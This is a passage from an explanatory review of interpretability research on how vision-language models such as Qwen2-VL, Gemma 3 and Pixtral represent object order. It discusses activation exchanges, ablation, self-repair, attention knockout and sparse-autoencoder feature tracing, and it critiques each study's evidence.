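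The backbone can carry location in this way without any picture. When Song and colleagues described the scene in text to the language models on which the three systems are built, exchanging the vectors at the objects' names also moved the score at the question's words, and it changed 10% to 20% of answers. The transfer therefore carries location from wherever the model first receives it, so finding the transfer in a vision-language model does not show whether the encoder or the backbone formed the location information.

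The location score also doesn't show whether the words receive an object's rank in the row or its column. Swapping two objects in a row changes both, so the score would move in the same direction either way. Shifting the objects without changing their order would separate the two. If the red square's inserted state came from a picture where the square was further right but had the same rank, the score should move only if the words receive its column.

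## Removing the early signal to test the later layers

Exchanging activations can show that the language backbone uses the encoder's order information, but ablation is needed to test whether the backbone can work without it. In ablation, an experimenter replaces a signal or component with zeros, a mean or a neutral value and runs the rest of the model as usual. If the model still answers correctly, another part of it supplied the missing information. If it fails, there may have been no other source, or the replacement may have damaged more than the experimenter intended.

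### Taking order out of the visual tokens

Cui and colleagues removed order information at the point where the encoder's output enters the backbone. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour alone in the centre of another picture. They also replaced all the background vectors with those from an empty picture, because the strips around the squares also carry order information. The backbone then received the right colours at the right tokens, but no vector indicated which square was on the left.

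The researchers made this replacement for rows of coloured squares, coloured shapes and real objects such as an apple or a key. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |

The large drops show that these models depend heavily on what the encoder supplies. However, Pixtral, another of the five models, showed no consistent drop. Cui and colleagues set chance at 33% and infer from the remaining accuracy that the backbone can partly compensate for the missing order.

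That baseline is probably too low. The question always names the middle item, so the answer is always one of the outer two. A model that recognized all three items and avoided repeating the one in the question would be right half the time without any information about their order. Against a 50% baseline, the scores of 54% to 64% show at most modest compensation, and Qwen2-VL-7B's 43% on objects shows none.

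Qwen2-VL-2B's 19% on objects is below even the lower baseline. A model that had lost only the order would guess among the three objects and score 33%, so the replacement must have damaged something else or biased the answers. It may have made the objects harder to recognize. It may also have given the model the wrong positions, because a vector from a centred object indicates the centre, and all three objects now have such vectors. Counting each type of wrong answer would help to distinguish these explanations. Names of absent objects would suggest a recognition problem, while repeating the middle object or choosing the one on the wrong side would suggest a bias.

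### Order formed in the backbone

Cui and colleagues found stronger evidence for compensation by combining the ablation with an interchange intervention. They removed the encoder's order information from both the clean and the counterfactual picture, then exchanged only the squares' tokens. In the intact Qwen2-VL-7B, this exchange had not reliably changed the answer at any layer. In the ablated model, it switched the answer to the square on the opposite side, but only in middle layers, between 11 and 20.

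Exchanging the red square's vectors at the backbone's input can't have any effect, because they come from the same picture of a lone red square and so are identical in both runs. By layer 11, they differ enough that exchanging them switches the answer. The backbone must therefore have added information about position before then, presumably using the row and column numbers and the sequence of the visual tokens, which the ablation leaves in place. In the ablated model, then, order information originates in roughly the first half of the backbone. Few of the experiments on object order show so clearly that a signal is absent at one site and used at a later one.

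The result applies only to pairs for which the ablated model answered correctly on both pictures, because the researchers discarded the rest. If its errors on the two pictures were independent, an accuracy of 60% would leave 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the pairs. For diagonal rows, between 18 and 46 pairs remained, depending on the direction in the question. When the researchers raised their target from 50 pairs to 100, they found no more usable pairs for 7 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 12 combinations of picture type and direction, or for 6 of Gemma's 12.

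Keeping only pairs in which the model got both pictures right helps exclude answers based on a color preference. The outer squares swap places between the two pictures, so a model that always chose red over blue would get one wrong, and the pair would be dropped. In most of the remaining pairs, the answer depended on where the squares were. But these pairs also over-represent pictures on which the backbone compensated successfully, so the exchange can show how the backbone forms order when it succeeds but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

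### What the backbone can do and what it normally does

Removing the encoder's signal doesn't show whether the backbone also forms order information when that signal is present, and neither does exchanging the squares in the intact model. The answer stayed the same after the exchange either because the backbone formed no order information at the squares, or because it did but the evidence from the surrounding strips outweighed it.

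Cui and colleagues favour the second explanation. They describe the backbone as enhancing the encoder's information, and point out that the order signal in the same middle layers is stronger when the objects form a vertical row. However, most of the plots they cite for this come from ablated models, which makes the plots weak evidence about intact ones. A more sensitive test would measure how far exchanging the squares shifts the score difference between the two answers, instead of whether it changes the answer. A small but consistent shift starting around layer 11 in the intact model would suggest that the backbone contributes even when the encoder's signal dominates.

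### Self-repair in language models

Researchers met the same ambiguity earlier in text-only models, where later components change after an ablation and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete plays. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's score while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets later layers respond.

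The total effect of removing a layer was often smaller than its direct effect, although it should be at least as large because removal also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Such responses were strongest for layers in the middle of the network, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, the random removal of units during training, so dropout couldn't explain its robustness.

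McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple circuits that look alike under ablation. Let u be the input, let x normally equal u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

In a simple circuit, an early component contributes x, a later one contributes f, and the output is x + f. With erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0. With true self-repair, f is 0 while x has its normal value u, and f becomes u when x is removed, so the output is always u. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the second circuit has a backup. In the first, the later component was cancelling x and stops once x is gone. The real model showed both patterns. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most regular, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. Yet almost all of that compensation came from later layers that stopped erasing,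 and little came from another attention layer taking over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the right word's score.

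Part of the repair came from arithmetic, with no component responding to the loss. Before it scores the possible next words, the model divides its final vector by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, and dividing by the smaller factor S′ enlarges everything that remains. If no other component changes, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

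Suppose the right word's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or about −0.2. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase part of a head's contribution. If a head adds x to the score and a neuron that depends on it adds −0.7x, together they add 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The neurons that did this differed between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the words where repair was strongest. They concluded that self-repair is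 unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is usually the release of an opposition already active in the intact model. A single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input, so they varied the size of the intervention.

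They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. For a given pair, let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's two activations, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the one under study. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose

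λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and the experimenter studies the true one. Then m is 3 and Δ is −4.

| Value inserted | Dose |
|---|---|
| 5, the neuron's own activation | +1 |
| 4, say the mean over a dataset | +0.5 |
| 3, the midpoint | 0 |
| 1, the activation on the false statement | −1 |
| 0 | −1.5 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint between its two activations removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to zero, the usual way to delete a neuron, goes beyond reversing its signal. The error grows as the two activations get closer. If they were 5 and 4.6, setting the neuron to zero would amount to a dose of −24, where −1 reverses the signal. An experimenter who uses zeros or a mean therefore applies a different, unchosen dose to every pair.

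At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict. For this they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the other statement under the corresponding dose. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ_r is the strength of r's response to the core. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight. Suppose own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3. In the intact model, where λ = 1, r contributes −2 to the right verdict. When λ = 0, it contributes +1. A researcher who saw only these two points might conclude that r had begun to compensate for the missing signal, although the strength of its response to the core did not change.

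The core could affect 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5, where the median prediction error was 9% of the component's range. In the small model GPT-2, on the task where researchers first reported backup heads, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

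This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in the components that fit the law, but weaker evidence for one explanation of self-repair in general. As the researchers acknowledge, the test doses lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves are close to a line. The line also fails beyond full reversal, where the response levels off, so it doesn't describe ablations in that range, such as the zero in the example above. The researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, and studied one main task at one position. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but swapping activations between two matched statements doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way deleting a head does.

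A release of opposition can't by itself explain how the ablated Qwen2-VL forms order information. A counterweight with nothing of its own to contribute stops pushing against the right answer when the core's signal disappears, but it can't tell the model which square is on the left. In the ablated picture, that information has to be computed from the tokens' places. However, the dose argument does suggest a way to find out whether this computation also runs in the intact model. Cui and colleagues tested only the two ends of a scale. An experimenter could instead mix the original and neutral vectors in steps:

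h(k) = (1 − k) · h_intact + k · h_neutral

Exchanging the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 at each value of k from 0 to 1 would show how much their order information shifts the score difference. If the shift stayed constant across k, that would indicate a second source that is always active. A sudden rise would indicate a backup that starts only when the encoder's signal is weak, and a gradual rise would mean that the backbone's contribution depends on how strong that signal is.

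### Choosing the replacement

All these results depend on what the experimenter replaces the missing signal with. If the replacement puts the model in a state that no input could produce, the model's behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Some of the usual replacements are more likely to do this than others.

| Replacement | Distance from normal states | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
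| Zeros | often large | changes the length of the residual stream and may reverse a signal instead of removing it |
| Mean of many vectors | usually smaller | the average may resemble no real vector, and may keep some of the signal |
| Vector from a random other input | each vector is normal, but not in this context | brings in information from the other input and gives noisy results |
| Vector from a neutral input | each vector is normal, but the combination may not be | the neutral input may have a value of the feature, such as "centre" |

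Rushing and Nanda compared the first three on one head in the last layer of a small model, using the words where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with zeros shortened the final vector for every word. Using a mean instead shortened it for 98.75% of words, and using a vector from other text shortened it for 90.66%. Zeros also tend to change the length most. With another head in the same layer, zeros sometimes raised the right word's score even though that head had been helping. No attention or feedforward layer came after it, so rescaling alone must have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zeros or holding the scaling factor fixed. Vectors from other inputs vary from one draw to the next, which is why McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

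Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, recommend replacing an object's visual tokens with the mean of all the visual tokens in the same picture. They think this mean stays within the range of states that the model has processed and removes only what is specific to the object. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they replaced the tokens of the object each question was about, one layer at a time, and compared how much this lowered the probability of the right answer on questions the model normally got right and on those it got wrong.

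The mean is probably a milder replacement than zeros, but it isn't necessarily a normal state. Vectors that point in different directions have an average that is shorter than a typical vector in the set. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. The mean also includes the object's own tokens, so a large object would leave traces in its replacement. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with zeros, most of the effects they report were similar. But for questions that offer two alternatives, such as whether a chain is black or yellow, zeros produced a weak difference between right and wrong answers that didn't appear with the mean, so at least some conclusions depend on the replacement.

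In the experiment on the squares, each neutral vector came from the encoder's output for a real picture, but no picture would lead the encoder to produce the combination, in which three separate squares are marked as central and the background holds no trace of them. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this contradiction rather than from the missing order information. A useful control would apply the same replacement but ask only which colours are in the picture. If the model still answered perfectly, the drop on order questions would be easier to attribute to that loss of order information.

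### Blocking attention

Attention knockout stops one group of tokens from attending directly to another, while leaving the second group's vectors intact. The experimenter sets the corresponding attention weights to zero, usually by adding minus infinity to the scores before the model converts them to weights. The remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to one.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, show how such a test can mislead. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name an object, to say where one object was relative to another, or to say where an object was in the picture. When they blocked the final token from attending to the visual tokens in every layer, accuracy on drawings of coloured shapes stayed at 100% for all three tasks, and accuracy on photographs changed by less than four percentage points. This could be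 misread as evidence that the final token never needs to attend to the picture directly, because the question tokens already carry the visual information.

Swapping activations gave a different result for naming objects. Salazar and colleagues ran the model on two pictures with the same question and replaced the vectors of all the question tokens, in every layer, with those from the other picture, so that the question tokens and the visual tokens held conflicting information. When the question asked for an object's name, the answer followed the visual tokens for every drawing and for 96.7% of photographs, so the model normally reads an object's identity directly from them. When the question asked about relative position, the answer followed the question tokens in 98% of cases for drawings and 91.4% for photographs.

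The researchers then tested whether the model could name the object using only the information in the question's tokens. They replaced the picture with random noise but gave these tokens the vectors they had when the model processed the original picture. The model still named every object in the drawings and 81.9% of those in photographs. The tokens therefore hold a usable copy of the object's identity, which the model does not use until it loses direct access to the picture. Salazar and colleagues call this almost full rerouting, in contrast to the partial compensation found in text models. They conclude that knockouts can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does.

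Their results concern how visual information reaches the answer, not where the model forms it. Knocking out attention among the visual tokens in the backbone's early layers could test origin more directly, because only attention can compare one square with another. But if the model still answered perfectly with the encoder's signal intact, this would show only that the encoder's order information is sufficient. The backbone might still form its own order information in every normal run.

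A narrow knockout is even harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues also blocked attention from the answer position to the relevant object, but in only one layer at a time. For questions that depend on finding an object, replacing the object's vectors lowered the log-probability of correct answers by up to 0.98 on average, while the knockout lowered it by at most 0.07. The answer position could still read the object in every other layer, or get the same information from the words, so the small effect doesn't mean that attention plays little part. Gupta and colleagues left these routes open deliberately to measure what each layer adds.

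### Several sufficient paths

A model may also be able to produce the same feature in several different sets of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for these alternative sets in two text models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model has to turn its representation of the name into one from which it can retrieve the answer. The researchers asked which layers have to process the name for the model to retrieve it.

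They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the name's vectors without changing the answer. Then they searched the layers up to that point for a small set that was enough to preserve the answer. They passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly from one chosen layer to the next, and filled the skipped layers with vectors from a run on "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English". In their illustration, the vectors could skip from the input to layer 4 and from there to layer 8, but not from the input to layer 5.

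For most facts, the search found a path of several layers with gaps between them. When the researchers let it continue into deeper layers, it found at least one other sufficient path for most facts, usually a longer one. Removing a layer from one path might therefore do little harm if another path remained, even if the model normally relied on the first.

Hochman and colleagues think the model uses the earlier, shorter path in an ordinary run. This is plausible, because the path ends where the ordinary computation has already produced what the answer requires. But they found it by skipping layers and inserting vectors from another prompt, which is a drastic intervention. Their result shows that the layers on this path are enough. In an ordinary run, every layer processes the name, so the skipped layers may contribute too.

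Redundancy of this kind would also affect the search for the origin of order. The encoder and the middle layers of Qwen2-VL's backbone are two known sources, and removing only the encoder's order information leaves the backbone's in place. To find out whether there are others, an experimenter would have to remove the encoder's order information and block the comparison of squares in the backbone. If accuracy on coloured squares then fell from 60% to the 50% expected from guessing between the outer two, these two sources would probably account for all the order information the model can use. If it stayed at 60%, the model must be getting the order some other way, for instance by comparing the squares' places at the words of the question.

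## Five models compared: similar use, different origins

The vision encoder and the language backbone can both produce order information, so two models could use it in the same way but get it from different places. Cui and colleagues found signs of this when they added more models to their study. The first version, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, covered only Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma 3 and reported similar mechanisms in both. The current version adds Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Mistral's Pixtral-12B.

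All five models go through the same three phases at the final token, but they differ in where the other exchanges work.

| Model | Final token holds the position | Exchanging strips switches the answer | Exchanging squares after ablation switches the answer | Verdict on origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | layers 20–22 of 28 | from the embeddings to about layer 24 | layers 11–20 | encoder, with the backbone as backup |
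| Qwen2-VL-2B | layers 18–21 of 28 | yes, including at the embeddings | yes | encoder, with the backbone as backup |
| Gemma 3 | late layers | at the embeddings for horizontal rows, but not for vertical ones | middle layers | encoder for horizontal rows |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | layers 22–25 of 36 | from layer 1, but not at the embeddings | layers 12–23 | encoder, entering through the first backbone layers |
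| Pixtral-12B | late layers | layers 8–17 only | layers 8–17 | backbone |

The diagnosis compares two starting points. Let s be the earliest site where exchanging strips switches the answer in the intact model, and let b be the earliest layer where exchanging squares switches it after the encoder's order information has been removed. Without that information, the backbone can derive order only from the positions of the visual tokens, so b indicates how many layers it needs to form order by itself. The encoder probably supplied the signal if s comes well before b, while the backbone probably formed it if s and b coincide.

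This rule has two weaknesses. First, the intact backbone may form order sooner than the ablated one, because it has more to work with. Second, s marks the arrival of position information in any form, including column numbers from which the backbone still has to compute the order, as in the invented model B.

### Qwen2-VL: a signal from the encoder

In Qwen2-VL-7B, s is at the embeddings and b is layer 11, so the evidence that the encoder supplies position information is strong. The claim that it supplies order as well as location depends on the mirrored-layout test, where the answers were divided between the two. Qwen2-VL-2B gave the same result, but it shares the larger model's vision encoder, so its result adds less evidence than an unrelated model's would.

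A separate group, led by a different Cui, has tested the next generation of the model by another method. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left every pixel of a photograph unchanged and mirrored only the column numbers that the encoder assigns to the patches. On a grid W columns wide, the patch in column w received the number

w′ = W − 1 − w

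They then did the same to the column numbers that the backbone assigns to the visual tokens. The questions asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, and the researchers focused on those that the model answered correctly for both the original photograph and its mirror image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the encoder's numbers changed 95.4% of these answers, while mirroring the backbone's changed 0.3%.

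The second figure is weak evidence by itself, because mirroring the column numbers hardly changes the attention in Qwen2.5-VL's backbone. But reversing the order of the visual tokens within each row also changed only 2.9% of all left-right answers, fewer than reversing the order of the rows did. Removing the horizontal position code from the encoder lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. On the 47 questions that the model still got right in both orientations, mirroring both the backbone's column numbers and the token order changed 29.8% of the answers. This is consistent with the backbone having a weak backup source of left-right information, though 47 questions is a small sample.

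The mirroring also suggests which encoder layers matter. Four of the 32 layers in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder attend across the whole picture, and the other 28 attend only within windows. Mirroring the column numbers in the last layer alone changed 72.5% of the answers, compared with 6.7% for all 28 windowed layers together. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that the position code is applied again in every layer, so this doesn't show where left and right are first represented. It does suggest that much of the position information reaching the backbone depends on the encoder's last layer, even though probes in the older Qwen2-VL could read the squares' order by layer 10.

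### Qwen3-VL: an onset that looks like the backbone

In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging the projected embeddings has no effect, but exchanging strips works from layer 1 of the backbone. A reader who knew only the first four models in the table might wrongly conclude that the encoder's output contains no usable order and that the backbone's first layers form it. The reader might then fine-tune the backbone and leave the encoder alone.

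The projected embeddings are only part of the encoder's output. DeepStack later adds three more sets of encoder vectors, which still come from the clean picture and carry the original order. A state exchanged at layer 1 includes at least the first set. In the ablated model, the backbone's own order information affects the answer only from layer 12, so s comes 11 layers before b. Cui and colleagues conclude that the order information originates in the encoder and enters through the backbone's first layers.

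This is the most likely explanation, but it is inferred from timing. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* notes that states from the early layers mix the injected vectors with what the backbone has already computed. Its results make the proposed route somewhat surprising. In Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the injected vectors changed no answers about the colour of objects in photographs, and setting them to zero lowered accuracy on questions about objects' attributes by only 0.3 percentage points. If the injected vectors can outweigh the main embeddings on order, then order and colour depend on visual information that enters the same model at different points. The paper describes its colour results as compatible with the account by Cui and colleagues, since it didn't test the order of several objects.

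The ablation in Qwen3-VL may also be incomplete. Unless it clears the injected vectors as well as the embeddings, the onset at layer 12 doesn't measure the backbone alone. Cui and colleagues say it replaces the visual embeddings, and they report accuracy after ablation only for the other four models.

Mirroring the column numbers provides better evidence because it changes the computation inside the encoder, and therefore all four entrances. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model of the same series, mirroring the encoder's column numbers changed 93.9% of 344 left-right answers. Mirroring the backbone's column numbers changed 2.0%, and reversing the token sequence changed 0.3%.

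With only two possible answers, any disturbance that made the model answer wrongly would also count as a change. Shifting the encoder's column numbers by half the picture's width, which isn't a mirror image, still changed 77.6% of the answers. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore compared random rearrangements of the columns. The share of answers that changed was 28 percentage points higher when a rearrangement reversed the order of the two objects than when it preserved it. On What'sUp, a set of photographs with four possible answers, mirroring the encoder's numbers moved 90.6% of left-right answers to the opposite side. These results make it very likely that Qwen3-VL takes left and right mainly from the encoder. They don't show whether the encoder supplies ranks or columns, and the researchers say they haven't tested where the relation is computed.

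A more direct test would exchange the strips at the main entrance alone, at the three later entrances alone, and at all four together. If the DeepStack explanation is right, the exchange at all four should switch the answer before any backbone processing, and the exchange at the later three should produce most of that effect. If the exchange at all four failed, the first backbone layers would be the better candidate. If it succeeded, the mirrored-layout test would still be needed to find out whether the encoder supplies order, because the exchange would also swap column numbers.

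### Pixtral: the case for the backbone

In Pixtral, exchanging strips has no effect at the embeddings or in the first seven backbone layers. It switches the answer in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where exchanging squares works after ablation. Cui and colleagues infer that the backbone forms the order, with little contribution from the encoder.

If the null result at the embeddings is sound, it is more informative than a positive one would be. If the encoder had supplied either ranks or column numbers in the strips, the exchange should have worked there. Pixtral's results fit a backbone that computes order from the tokens' own positions. An early exchange should not affect such a backbone, because it leaves those positions unchanged, but a later one should.

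The strips in Pixtral were narrower, though. They were two tokens wide on a 15 by 15 grid, so two of them covered 60 of the 225 tokens, or just over a quarter, if they ran the full height of the picture. In Qwen2-VL, the strips covered two thirds. The Pixtral test could therefore have missed position information that the encoder spread more widely. Gemma 3's strips were also only as wide as its squares, and the exchange still worked for horizontal rows, but Pixtral's encoder may spread the information differently.

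A second difficulty is that exchanging the squares alone switches Pixtral's answer in layers 8 to 17 after ablation, but not in the intact model. If the ablated and intact models used the same mechanism, and no signal from the encoder outweighed it, the exchange should have worked in the intact model too. The intact backbone may add order to the background tokens as well as to the squares, perhaps because the encoder has already spread information about each object into the background. The order would then still originate in the backbone, but the matching windows wouldn't show that the computations match.

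Pixtral's poor performance is a further problem. It answers 55% of the questions about squares correctly, 55% of those about shapes and 63% of those about objects, where guessing between the outer two would give 50%. On questions about the shape to the left, it scores only 25%. The researchers used only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both pictures, a condition that guessing would meet a quarter of the time. Because so few pairs qualified, the results come from 50 pairs instead of 100, and from very few in some of the ablated conditions. For horizontal rows and for shapes, the researchers found a clean switch in one band of layers, which lucky guesses alone would be unlikely to produce. The switch was weak for vertical rows of squares and objects.

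Removing the encoder's order information changed Pixtral's accuracy in inconsistent ways:

| Pictures | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 55% | 41% |
| Shapes | 55% | 78% |
| Objects | 63% | 42% |

If the encoder contributed no order information and the ablation did nothing else, all three figures should have stayed about the same. The rise on shapes could mean that the encoder supplies a misleading signal, or that shapes are easier to recognize when their vectors come from pictures of a single shape. The falls on squares and objects could mean that the ablation removed a useful signal or damaged other information. None of these explanations strengthens the verdict. The measure may also be unstable, since the figures for Gemma 3 after ablation fell from 64%, 82% and 77% in the study's first version to 57%, 64% and 54% in the current one.

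Pixtral can evidently use left and right very well, and the sentence-completion format may be what hinders it. On composite photographs from What'sUp, it scored 44% when it had to complete a sentence but 97% when the question named two options. In the two-option test, an answer counted only if it was right with the options in both orders, so guessing would give 25%. Under the same rule, Gemma 3 scored 79% and Qwen2-VL-2B scored 82%. This experiment, by Cui and colleagues, casts doubt on their suggestion that Pixtral does badly because it has to rely on the backbone's weaker mechanism.

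Results on the same photographs hint that the encoder's output matters. Adding directions learned by position probes to Pixtral's visual embeddings corrected 6 of its 15 errors, while adding random directions corrected one. On another set of photographs, the probe directions corrected 12 of 44 errors, and random directions again corrected one. The backbone therefore responds to position directions at a site where exchanging strips of the squares pictures had no effect. This doesn't prove that the encoder normally supplies the order, and the numbers are small.

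Repeating the strip exchange with two-option questions would address several of these problems. Pixtral would answer almost all of the questions correctly, so there would be enough pairs, and few would rest on lucky guesses. The researchers could also widen the strips until each covered nearly half the picture. If the switch still began at layer 8, the evidence that the feature forms in the backbone would be much stronger. If it appeared at the embeddings, the current conclusion would be wrong or would hold only for the sentence format.

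### Gemma 3: a difference between the axes

Where Gemma 3 forms its order information seems to depend on whether the row is horizontal or vertical. Exchanging strips of the encoder's output switches the answer for horizontal rows but not for vertical ones. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder's output lacks vertical order information. The model still answers about 95% of the questions about squares in vertical rows correctly, so it must get their order from somewhere.

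The word "lacks" is too strong, because the researchers also report that their encoder probes behaved the same way for vertical rows as for horizontal ones. A linear probe can read vertical position in the encoder, so the exchange shows at most that the backbone doesn't use it there. If the visual tokens run row by row, all the tokens of a higher square come before those of a lower one, so the backbone could instead get the order from the sequence, much as it does with words.

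The accuracy after ablation doesn't fit this explanation well. If the backbone formed vertical order without the encoder's help, the ablation should have left those answers mostly intact. Gemma's overall accuracy on squares after ablation was 57%. If that figure gives horizontal and vertical questions equal weight, and accuracy on the vertical ones had stayed at 95%, accuracy on the horizontal ones would have to be

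2 × 57% − 95% = 19%

That is far below the 50% expected from guessing between the outer squares, so accuracy on vertical questions probably fell too, either because the encoder supplies vertical information that the strips didn't capture or because the ablation damaged something else. Separate figures for the two axes would help show which explanation is right.

Other models also treat the axes differently, though not in a way that confirms the result for Gemma. In Qwen3-VL-4B, mirroring the encoder's row numbers changed 51.5% of answers about above and below, which is close to what guessing would produce. The figure for left and right was 93.9%. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports inserting average position vectors at layer 16 of two other models. In the Qwen model, this moved answers towards the inserted position by about 0.22 for left and right but only 0.07 for above and below.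 In LLaVA, it worked in one of two answer formats for left and right and in neither for above and below. These insertions were made inside the backbone, so they show a difference in use but provide no evidence about origin.

Cui, Yang and colleagues didn't test Gemma 3 or Pixtral, so the conclusions about these two models still rest on one group's experiments. Their method would suit Gemma, because mirroring its encoder's learned position vectors from top to bottom would change the encoder's position information across the whole picture, with no need to choose strips. If the answers to vertical questions stayed the same, they would probably come from the backbone.

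### The counterexample

If the verdicts on the five models hold, how a model uses order does not establish where that order formed. Qwen2-VL and Pixtral would be a counterexample to that inference, since both have the three phases at the final token but would form order in different places. Gemma 3 would be a counterexample by itself, because the three phases appear for vertical rows too. Qwen3-VL is a different kind of case, since its order seems to come from the encoder, as in Qwen2-VL, and only the route into the backbone differs.

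The counterexample from real models therefore depends on the two least certain conclusions. If both are wrong, all five models might get their order from the encoder. The invented models A and B would still show that the inference is invalid, but we would know of no real models that differ in this way.

The same reasoning limits what one can expect of a sixth model. The probability of each origin, given that the three phases appear, follows from Bayes' rule:

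P(encoder | phases) / P(backbone | phases) = [P(phases | encoder) / P(phases | backbone)] × [P(encoder) / P(backbone)]

If the phases are equally likely with either origin, the first ratio on the right is 1, and observing them leaves the odds unchanged. The strip exchanges might still be a reason to favor the encoder, because they suggest that four of the five models rely on it for at least horizontal rows, but three of those four models come from the same developer.

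## Tracing learned features across layers and training

Probes and exchanges test for a feature that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as the order of the squares. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network, trained separately from the model, that rewrites a layer's vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

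Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the directions, and zᵢ is the activation of dᵢ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once, so almost all activations are zero for any one input. In Gemma 2 2B, a text model from Google, the vectors have 2,304 entries, and one published set of dictionaries has about 16,000 directions per layer. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it most, such as passages about dark matter.

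### Matching directions between layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace a learned feature backward by looking for similar directions just upstream. A layer's output is the sum of the residual stream it receives, the output of its attention heads, and the output of its MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Each of these has its own dictionary. If f is the feature's direction and all directions have length 1, the score for site P is the highest cosine similarity between f and any direction d in that site's dictionary:

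s(P) = max (f · d), over all d in the dictionary of P

The score is 1 if the site has an identical direction and 0 if its best match is perpendicular. Laptev and colleagues compare the score for the previous layer's residual stream, s(R), with the scores for the attention output, s(A), and the MLP output, s(M):

| s(R) | s(A) or s(M) | Likely history of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | inherited from the previous layer |
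| high | high | altered by this layer |
| low | high | newly written by this layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

Suppose f = (0.6, 0.8), the best match in the previous layer is (1, 0) and the best match in the MLP output is (0, 1). Then s(R) = 0.6 and s(M) = 0.8, so the MLP has probably altered an existing feature. If f were (0.1, 0.995), s(R) would be only 0.1 and the feature would count as newly written.

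Real cases are less clear. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature on the path towards particle physics has an s(R) of 0.3, from a feature about dark matter, and an s(M) of 0.82, from one about datasets and measurements. Laptev and colleagues class it as altered, but it would count as newly written under the s(R) cutoff of 0.5 that they use in another experiment. The label depends partly on where they set the boundary between high and low, which they do separately for each layer.

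"Newly written" is also a weaker claim when the match is in the attention output, because attention may only have copied the feature from another token.

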